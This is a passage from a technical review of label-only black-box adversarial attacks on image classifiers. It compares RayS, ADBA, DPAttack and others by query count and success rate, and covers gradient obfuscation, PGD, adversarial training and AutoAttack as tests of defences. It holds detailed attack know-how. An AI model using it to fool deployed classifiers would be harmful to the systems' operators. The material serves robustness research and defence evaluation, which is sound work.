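The estimate has the right order of magnitude for the small images but is far too high for ResNet-50. It assumes a linear loss and independent gradient signs, and at least one of these assumptions must fail badly on ImageNet. The flat medians therefore don't confirm the linear model. Under that model, the query count can be independent of n when D/ε is fixed, but here D/ε rose twelvefold and RayS still didn't need more queries.

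Another problem with the comparison is that the competing attacks were originally designed for the L2 norm, as Chen and Gu point out. They blame this for Sign-OPT's weak results. The mismatch matters more on large images. If the entries of a perturbation follow a normal distribution, the largest magnitude is about 3.8 times the standard deviation on a CIFAR-10 image and 4.6 times on a 224 × 224 image, whereas the ratio is always 1 for a sign vector.

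Such a perturbation must have an L2 length of at most 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ResNet-50 to keep its largest entry below ε. These limits are 4.5 and 2.2 times the white-box distances in the table, so a successful L2 attack had to come about twice as close to the white-box result on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. In Ma and colleagues' tests on ResNet-101, a similar network, Sign-OPT reached an average L2 distance of 4.8 after 10,000 queries, so the 36% success rate on ResNet-50 is not surprising.

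Even without this mismatch, there is evidence that gradient estimation gets harder in high dimension. Cheng and colleagues scored OPT by L2 distance, the quantity it minimises. After roughly 130,000 queries, its average distance was 1.02 times the white-box distance on MNIST, 1.43 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.43 times on ResNet-50. With similar numbers of queries, the Boundary Attack's ratios were 1.12, 1.56 and 3.09. The networks still differ, but the ratios rise in the order one would expect if random probes become less informative as n grows.

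### Different networks with the same number of inputs

Query counts can vary considerably between networks even when n is the same. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 attacks that use scores or labels, including RayS. Its ImageNet tests used 1,000 validation images, one from each class. Among the label-only attacks that search at random instead of estimating a gradient, RayS did best in both untargeted and targeted tests. CISA, which uses gradients from a substitute model, was the best label-only attack overall.

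Zheng and colleagues compared networks by dividing each attack's average number of queries by its success rate. For most attacks, this ratio was higher on ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 and the older VGG-19, although all four normally take 224 × 224 images. Inception V3 was at least as resistant as the two newer networks against some attacks, including Sign-OPT. The differences among networks with the same input size are another reason not to attribute RayS's higher median on Inception V3 to that network's larger input.

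Zheng and colleagues attribute the differences to the shape of the decision boundary. They plotted predicted classes on planes through randomly chosen images and found small, fragmented regions for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 and more continuous ones for the other networks. Images that resisted many attacks also lay further from the boundary in such plots. This fits the role of D in the theory, although a plane shows very little of a 150,528-dimensional space.

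The choice of test images matters less. In the same benchmark, average results changed little across five random sets of 1,000 images, even though the number of queries varied greatly between images.

### How fine the successful directions can be

At least half of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 never used a block smaller than 588 values, as calculated earlier from the median. The same calculation gives a limit for each of the four networks.

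| Network | Median queries | Latest possible stage | Blocks at that stage | Values per block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 47 | 5 | 32 | about 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 343.5 | 8 | 256 | 12 |
| ResNet-50 | 296 | 8 | 256 | 588 |
| Inception V3 | 370 | 8 | 256 | about 1,050 |

The limit is the same for the last three networks, although n varies by a factor of 87. Each block has more values on the larger images.

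These are upper limits, and the typical search was probably coarser. On ResNet-50, an attack that reaches stage 8 within 296 queries has used 255 on fast checks, which leaves 41, enough for only two or three binary searches. If instead a quarter of the flips pass the fast check and each binary search takes 16 queries, the attack tries about 59 directions and stops in stage 5. At that stage the image has 32 blocks of 4,704 values, and each block covers 21 rows of one colour channel.

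A direction with 256 blocks cannot equal the pixel-level gradient sign, because it changes sign at most 255 times along the flattened image. Liu and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, stretches of equal sign among the largest 2% of gradient entries are only about one value long. If the gradient's signs were independent, the best choice of 256 block signs would match only 51.6% of them. Correlations between neighbouring values raise this figure, but any block in which the gradient changes sign will still have some signs wrong.

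### Success rates under smaller query limits

With a few thousand queries, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack can all fool an undefended network on nearly every image, so a lower query limit is a better test of efficiency. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the three attacks at a range of query limits, on 200 images with ε = 0.05. The targets were ResNet-50 and a large CLIP model that takes 336 × 336 images (n = 338,688). The CLIP model classified photographs of everyday objects from the ObjectNet dataset by choosing the category whose text description fit best. The table shows success rates in percent for hierarchical RayS, ADBA and the version of DPAttack that chooses its pattern size separately for each image.

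| Query limit | RayS, ResNet-50 | ADBA, ResNet-50 | DPAttack, ResNet-50 | RayS, CLIP | ADBA, CLIP | DPAttack, CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 | 13.0 | 20.5 | 50.0 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| 3,000 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 88.5 |

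The ResNet-50 results agree well with the 2020 test. RayS succeeded on all 200 images within a limit of 5,000 queries, using a median of 263 queries and an average of 522.

DPAttack's advantage is largest when few queries are allowed. At 50 queries on ResNet-50, it succeeded more than twice as often as ADBA, but at 1,000 queries the gap was four percentage points, or eight of the 200 images. With a sample of this size, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

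The CLIP results contain a clear sign of such noise. When the limit rose from 30,000 to 40,000 queries, RayS's success rate fell from 96.5% to 95.5%, and its average number of queries fell from 3,024 to 1,211. RayS always starts from the same vector and flips blocks in the same order, so raising the limit cannot turn a success into a failure on the same image. The two runs probably used different images, unless the table contains an error.

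Liu and colleagues also reran HopSkipJump on ResNet-50. It succeeded on 20.5% of the images within 500 queries and on 21.0% within 5,000, which is close to Chen and Gu's 19.9% and well below the rate reported in the original HopSkipJump paper. If high dimension only slowed the attack, its success rate should keep rising with more queries. The success rate of TtBA, a newer attack that also estimates the direction of the boundary, rose from 19.0% to 67.5% over the same range. HopSkipJump's plateau therefore seems more likely to come from its settings or its L-infinity version, so its sharp drop in success from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet is weak evidence about dimension.

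### What the CLIP results say about dimension

All three attacks needed more queries on the CLIP model. RayS succeeded on 51.0% of the images within 200 queries on ResNet-50, but needed 1,000 to reach the same rate on CLIP. ADBA reached 49.5% within 100 queries on ResNet-50 and within 500 on CLIP. For these two attacks, the number of queries grew fivefold while n grew by a factor of 2.25.

Higher dimension is unlikely to explain the whole increase in queries between these two tests, although the increase could seem to support Liu and colleagues' statement that the efficiency of RayS-like methods "deteriorates rapidly as the dimensionality grows". If dimension were the only cause, the query count would have to grow roughly as n². In the linear model, even flipping one sign at a time takes a number of queries that grows no faster than n in the two cases considered earlier, which would raise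 the count by a factor of at most 2.25.

The model and the images also changed, and changing the network can matter a lot even at the same image size. In DPAttack's ablation, ADBA's search from the all-ones start succeeded within 500 queries on 75.5% of the images on the transformer ViT-B-32, compared with 87.5% for ADBA on ResNet-50. CLIP is also a transformer, but a much larger one. The available results do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from image size.

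The tests do show that attacks can succeed with relatively few queries even when n is large. RayS fooled ResNet-50 on every image with at most 5,000 queries, about a thirtieth of the number of input values. DPAttack can succeed with far fewer. A version with one fixed pattern size succeeded on 20.5% of the ResNet-50 images within five queries and on 37.0% within ten. On CLIP, it succeeded on 21.5% of the images within ten queries.

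Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 cases, so an attack that succeeds within five queries has learned almost nothing about the individual signs of the gradient. It must have started with a pattern that was already nearly good enough. (Liu and colleagues chose the fixed pattern size because it gave the highest average success rate, so a new attacker might do slightly worse.)

### Reducing the search dimension directly

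Another way to test the role of dimension is to keep the image and network fixed and shrink the space in which the attack searches. *Spanning Attack* (2020) used a small set of unlabelled data to do this and found that it reduced the number of queries for black-box attacks in general.

Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hard-label Manifolds*, applied the idea to HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and RayS. They mainly studied whether efficient attacks produce images that stay closer to natural ones, but they also recorded success rates. For HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, the attack searched for a direction on a 16 × 16 grid and enlarged it to 32 × 32 by bilinear interpolation before adding it to the CIFAR-10 image. This reduces the search from 3,072 dimensions to 768.

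RayS doesn't estimate a gradient, so it can't be adapted by computing that estimate on a smaller grid. Garcia and colleagues instead changed how fast its blocks shrink. One version skipped every other stage, going from 1 block to 4, 16, 64 and so on, and reached single entries after about 1,400 directions instead of 4,100. Two others kept the blocks large for longer by spending two and four times as long at each stage. The table shows success rates in percent on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, for 100 images and ε = 0.031.

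| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 14,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RayS | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| RayS, two stages at a time | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| RayS, twice as long at each stage | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RayS, four times as long at each stage | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| HopSkipJump | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| HopSkipJump, 16 × 16 | 82 | 94 | 97 |
| Sign-OPT | 52 | 71 | 79 |
| Sign-OPT, 16 × 16 | 21 | 29 | 36 |

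The changes hardly affected RayS, whose average L-infinity distance was 0.01 in every case. Results on a defended network were also close. Garcia and colleagues explain that RayS doesn't estimate a gradient, and they note that its hierarchical search already adjusts the block size as it goes. The second point is more convincing, because RayS begins with a one-dimensional search and adds dimensions only as needed, so reducing the dimension in advance has little benefit.

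However, the experiment isn't very sensitive to differences in speed. Half of RayS's successful attacks on Chen and Gu's CIFAR-10 network took fewer than 344 queries, so most of any difference would have disappeared by 4,000 queries. The altered versions also change only the schedule, without capping the number of blocks. Because RayS tries large blocks first, a cap of 256 blocks would not change any search that ended by stage 8, which includes at least half of the successful attacks on ResNet-50.

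The smaller grid hurt Sign-OPT on CIFAR-10. The cosine formula implies that a fourfold reduction in dimension doubles the cosine between the estimate and the part of the gradient that the grid can represent. But the attack loses the rest of the gradient, and this loss evidently outweighed the gain. Garcia and colleagues also compared the first gradient estimate with the true gradient on 50 images. The average L2 error fell from 69.3 to 55.9 for HopSkipJump but only from 40.7 to 40.6 for Sign-OPT.

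On ImageNet, the smaller grid raised the success rate after 8,000 queries by a factor of 1.4 for HopSkipJump and 2.1 for Sign-OPT. This is consistent with random probes being the main obstacle on large images and lost detail being the main obstacle on small ones. But the ImageNet attacks used the L2 norm and the CIFAR-10 attacks used the L-infinity norm, so image size may not fully explain the reversal.

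### Changing only the resolution

*GreedyPixel* (2025) tests an attack that changes an image greedily, pixel by pixel, at several resolutions. At a fixed ε of 4/255, or about 0.016, the attack's success rate fell as the resolution rose when queries were limited. Without a query limit, the success rate approached 100% on high-resolution images too, but the attack needed more queries.

The attack uses many more queries than a block search. Its returns diminished only beyond about 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet. It uses eight queries per pixel, so 100,000 queries cover 12,500 pixels, about a quarter of a 224 × 224 image. The tenfold increase is not far from the factor of seven that the linear model gives for flipping single entries when D stays the same, though both query counts are round numbers and the networks differ. RayS avoids such small steps in its early stages, so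 the result does not carry over to block searches.

Zheng and colleagues examine input dimensionality, among other factors, for label-only attacks. But their benchmark uses existing pretrained networks, and a network trained at one image size may behave differently at another.

A cleaner test would train the same architecture on the same pictures at several sizes and attack each network at the same ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained such a set of networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but attacked them with PGD. No published study seems to have attacked such a set with RayS, ADBA or DPAttack. For networks with ordinary training, the linear model predicts that a block search would need the same number of queries or fewer as the images grow, while flipping one sign at a time would need more.

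## Ray search as a test of defended models

An attacker with full access to a model can ignore everything except the labels, so a good white-box attack should never do worse than a label-only one. In 2020, Chen and Gu found three published defences on which RayS beat the standard white-box attack by 18 to 28 percentage points. The white-box attack had followed misleading gradients, which made the defences look much stronger than they were.

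### PGD and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is PGD, which repeats FGSM's step at a smaller size:

1. Start at the clean image or at a random point in the cube of permitted images.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every input value by η in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If a value is now more than ε from where it started, move it back to the limit. Keep all values between 0 and 1.
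4. Go back to step 2.

Chen and Gu used η = 0.007 and ε = 0.031, so five steps in one direction move a pixel value from the centre of the cube to its edge. The other 95 of the 100 steps mainly fix signs that were right at the clean image but are wrong further out.

Adversarial training uses the same attack to harden a network. Ordinary training chooses weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training, in the version that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, minimises the average of

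max L(x + δ), taken over all δ whose entries lie between −ε and +ε.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so each training step uses PGD to search for a δ that gives a high loss, then trains the network to classify x + δ correctly. If this works, the network gives the same label throughout the cube around most images, so the decision boundary has moved outwards.

A network can also resist PGD without moving the boundary, if its gradients fail to lead PGD to adversarial examples that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Attacks built to get around it broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The paper concluded that Madry and colleagues' adversarial training did not rely on the effect.

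### How gradients mislead an attack

In the simplest case, someone multiplies all of a network's scores by 100. Suppose the network has two classes and gives the true class a score 2 points higher than the other, so the wrong class has a probability of 0.12. After the multiplication, the lead is 200 and the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its probability, so every entry of the gradient is also zero. PGD moves according to the signs of these entries, so it stays at its starting point, but the network still classifies every image as before.

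In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. An improved version of PGD that used cross-entropy lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, but a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

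Gradients can also be large and point the wrong way. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single input value that starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and 2. Moving right lowers the scores of both classes, but the true class's score falls faster at first. The gradient therefore leads PGD right to 2, where the true class is still ahead. Moving left increases the true class's lead at first, but further out the other class overtakes it. PGD misses this successful attack because one part of the loss, the true class's score, dominates the gradient.

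The same thing happens in real networks. Ma, Huang and colleagues ran PGD on four CIFAR-10 defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, including the three that RayS had exposed. PGD fooled these models more often when it only raised the highest wrong score than when it attacked the difference between that score and the true class's score. Raising only the wrong score was less effective on a network with standard adversarial training. They identify label smoothing, in which the training targets give the correct class slightly less than 100%, as one of the major causes of the imbalance.

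### Why ray search avoids the fault

The boundary radius ρ(s) depends only on where the label changes. If two networks give every image the same label, RayS makes the same queries to both and ends with the same radius. Multiplying a network's scores by 100 therefore has no effect on the attack.

Ray search also avoids the trap in the example with one input value, where only moving left changes the label within the permitted range. RayS starts with the vector (1) and finds the successful direction on its first move, when it flips the vector to (−1). More generally, ray search compares directions at the point where the label changes, so misleading slopes near the clean image do not affect the comparison.

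Chen and Gu explain their results by the choice of loss. Suppose a model assigns the true class a probability of 0.5 on each of two altered images. On the first, a single wrong class has 0.49, while on the second, nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.5 equally. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, so it is the same for both images, although the first is much closer to changing its label. A score-based attack that maximizes the same loss has the same weakness, even if it never computes a gradient.

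Randomised defences affect the labels as well as the gradients. If a network adds noise before it classifies, the same query near the boundary can return different labels, so a single fast check is no longer reliable. Croce and Hein left one of their own attacks out of their tests on randomised defences for a similar reason. It returns images so close to the boundary that a small random variation is likely to restore the original label. An attacker could repeat each query and take the majority label, but this multiplies the number of queries.

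### RayS and PGD on five defences

Chen and Gu tested five CIFAR-10 defences on 1,000 random test images, with ε = 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. Besides adversarial training, they chose four variants of it:

- TRADES changes the training loss to get a better balance between accuracy on clean images and robustness.
- Sensible Adversarial Training stops altering a training image once the network gets it wrong.
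- Feature Scattering creates its training examples by spreading out the network's internal representations of the images, without using their labels.
- Adversarial Interpolation alters the labels as well as the images.

The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly. The margin attack is PGD with a loss based on the difference between the true class's score and the highest score of any other class.

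| Defence | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Margin attack, 100 steps | SignHunter | RayS | HopSkipJump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 54.0 | 76.8 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 71.6 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 42.5 | 66.6 |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 54.8 | 67.3 | 44.5 | 70.0 |
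| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 73.6 | 46.9 | 70.5 |

On the first two networks, where the gradients are informative, RayS trails PGD by 3.4 and 1.0 points. A search that uses only labels thus does nearly as well as 100 gradient-sign steps. This result supports the comparison with FGSM better than a success rate near 100% on an undefended network would, because both attacks fail on more than half of the images here.

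More queries probably would not close the remaining gap. Chen and Gu report that RayS's results stopped changing after around 10,000 iterations. If an iteration is one flip, the search had by then tried flipping each value on its own about twice. It had probably reached local optima on many images, and some of these were worse than what PGD found.

On the other three networks, accuracy under RayS is 17.6, 25.9 and 28.4 points lower than under PGD. If RayS had recovered the gradient sign at the clean image, it should have been weak in much the same way as PGD. It probably ended on other sign vectors, which helped here. These results support RayS as an attack but count against describing it as a way of approximating FGSM.

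SignHunter maximizes cross-entropy, as PGD does, and its results were within about three points of PGD's on all five networks. PGD's weakness therefore comes partly from this loss. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, also did better than PGD on Adversarial Interpolation, though it was more than 20 points behind RayS there.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs of useless gradients, including that an attack with less access beats a white-box attack. The others are that one large step beats many small ones, that random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, that a larger ε does not help the attacker, and that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat these signs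 as a conclusive test, although the signs miss some cases. Whether the first sign appears also depends on which attack is used. On Adversarial Interpolation, SignHunter did not beat the margin attack, so comparing only those two would have missed a problem that RayS exposed.

### What stronger white-box attacks found

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image and counts the model as fooled if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the model's output scores.

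One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences. In its untargeted form, this loss is

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the true class's score, z_other is the highest wrong score, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom by 100, so the loss does not change. The targeted form, which AutoAttack uses, aims at nine wrong classes one at a time.

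The next table compares RayS with these attacks on the same kinds of defence, giving the percentage of images still classified correctly. The RayS figure for adversarial training is 50.7% instead of 54.0%. Chen and Gu reported 54.0% in their paper for a network they had retrained, and later published 50.7% for Madry and colleagues' original network, which AutoAttack also used.

| Defence | Designers' own figure | RayS | Ratio loss, untargeted | Ratio loss, targeted | AutoAttack |
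| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, original network | 47.0 | 50.7 | 46.0 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 56.4 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 57.2 | 42.5 | 48.4 | 35.9 | 34.2 |
| Feature Scattering | 60.6 | 44.5 | 49.0 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.7 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

RayS overstated the accuracy of every network by 4 to 10 points. The comparison is slightly uneven because AutoAttack ran on all 10,000 test images, while RayS apparently ran on 1,000 in most rows. However, a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of only about 1.6 points.

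RayS still corrected most of PGD's error on the three weak defences. On Feature Scattering, for example, robust accuracy was 70.4% under PGD and 36.6% under AutoAttack, and RayS closed about three-quarters of that gap. RayS also ranked the five defences in nearly the same order as AutoAttack. Both put TRADES first, adversarial training second and the other three behind them, whereas PGD with 100 steps rated Adversarial Interpolation the most robust and adversarial training the least.

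The columns for the ratio loss show that the gradients of the weak defences still contained useful information. PGD with the untargeted loss did worse than RayS on all three, but changing the objective to target one wrong class at a time made it better than RayS by 7 to 9 points.

RayS therefore catches large errors in a defence's reported accuracy but can miss moderate ones. Chen and Gu list results for 16 networks in their code repository, and on 12 of them accuracy under RayS was higher than the designers had reported. One of these is MMA, a form of adversarial training that tries to increase each image's distance from the boundary. Its designers reported 47.2%, and accuracy was 47.7% under RayS but 41.4% under AutoAttack. Chen and Gu warn in the repository that RayS can give higher figures than white-box attacks on truly robust models, and they refer readers to AutoAttack for the best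 estimate.

AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds too. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports a newer attack that succeeds more often than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust models. AutoAttack is still a common standard test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to test robustness.

### Average decision boundary distance

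Accuracy at a single ε does not show how far beyond the bound an image's decision boundary lies, so Chen and Gu also report the average decision boundary distance. This is the smallest L-infinity change that alters an image's label, as estimated by a search, averaged over all test images. It needs only labels and does not depend on a choice of ε. Because it includes failed attacks, it avoids the bias of averaging over successful attacks alone.

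A search can only overestimate each distance, so the average is too high whenever the search misses the nearest boundary point on some images. The table shows how much the measured value depends on the search.

| Defence | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 0.202 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 0.170 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
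| Feature Scattering | 0.175 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.169 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

Each row contains three estimates of the same quantity. For the adversarially trained network, Sign-OPT's estimate is more than five times that of RayS, and even the RayS value is an upper limit. A distance therefore means little unless the search and its query budget are reported with it.

Comparisons between networks are more reliable. All three searches rank adversarial training and TRADES above the other defences, and HopSkipJump's distances are 1.5 to 1.6 times those of RayS on every network. The bias seems to be similar across these five networks, but it need not be similar for a new defence. If the shape of a network's boundary traps the search in poor local optima, the measured distance rises even though the boundary is no farther from the input.

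The average also doesn't show how the distances are spread. Two images with distances of 0.01 and 0.07 have the same average as two with distances of 0.04, but at ε = 0.031 an attacker can fool one of the first pair and neither of the second. In Chen and Gu's repository, the defences TRADES and Backward Smoothing both have an average distance of 0.0403, but RayS leaves 57.3% accuracy on one and 55.1% on the other.

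One could reduce the bias by running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. One of these could be the part of AutoAttack that uses gradients to look for the smallest change. The result would still be an upper bound on the true smallest distance, but a single search's failures would affect it less.

### Later attacks with 1,000 queries

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks with much smaller budgets of at most 1,000 queries per image. They attacked one WideResNet for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10, using 200 images for each. The table gives the success rates and the median number of queries among successful attacks.

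| Attack | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, median queries | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | 10.5% | 149 | 4.5% | 140 |
| RayS | 44.5% | 91 | 20.5% | 222 |
| ADBA | 45.0% | 58 | 20.0% | 101 |
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 50.5% | 73 | 22.5% | 143 |
| DPAttack, size chosen per image | 48.5% | 90 | 21.0% | 83 |

The numbers of images on which RayS and ADBA succeed differ by one on each network. DPAttack with a fixed block size succeeds on 12 more images than RayS on ImageNet and 4 more on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 lead is too small to rule out chance. The table supports Liu and colleagues' claim that their method has the highest success rate, but the new attacks improve on RayS far less here than on undefended networks with small query limits.

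ADBA still saves queries because it uses fewer to compare directions. Its median query count on CIFAR-10 is less than half that of RayS, and the two attacks succeed about equally often. Choosing a block size for each image did not raise DPAttack's success rate on either network.

A limit of 1,000 queries is useful for comparing label-only attacks, but it is a poor test of the defence. On a CIFAR-10 image, RayS cannot search blocks smaller than six values within that limit, and an attack on a defended network can tolerate few wrong signs. In the 2020 test, 40,000 queries fooled the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 38% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 20.5% at 1,000 queries on a different network. Although the networks differ, the gap suggests that a longer search would succeed on many of the images for which 1,000 queries are not enough.

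Some defences monitor incoming queries for patterns that suggest a search, and neither accuracy under attack nor boundary distance measures how well such monitoring works.
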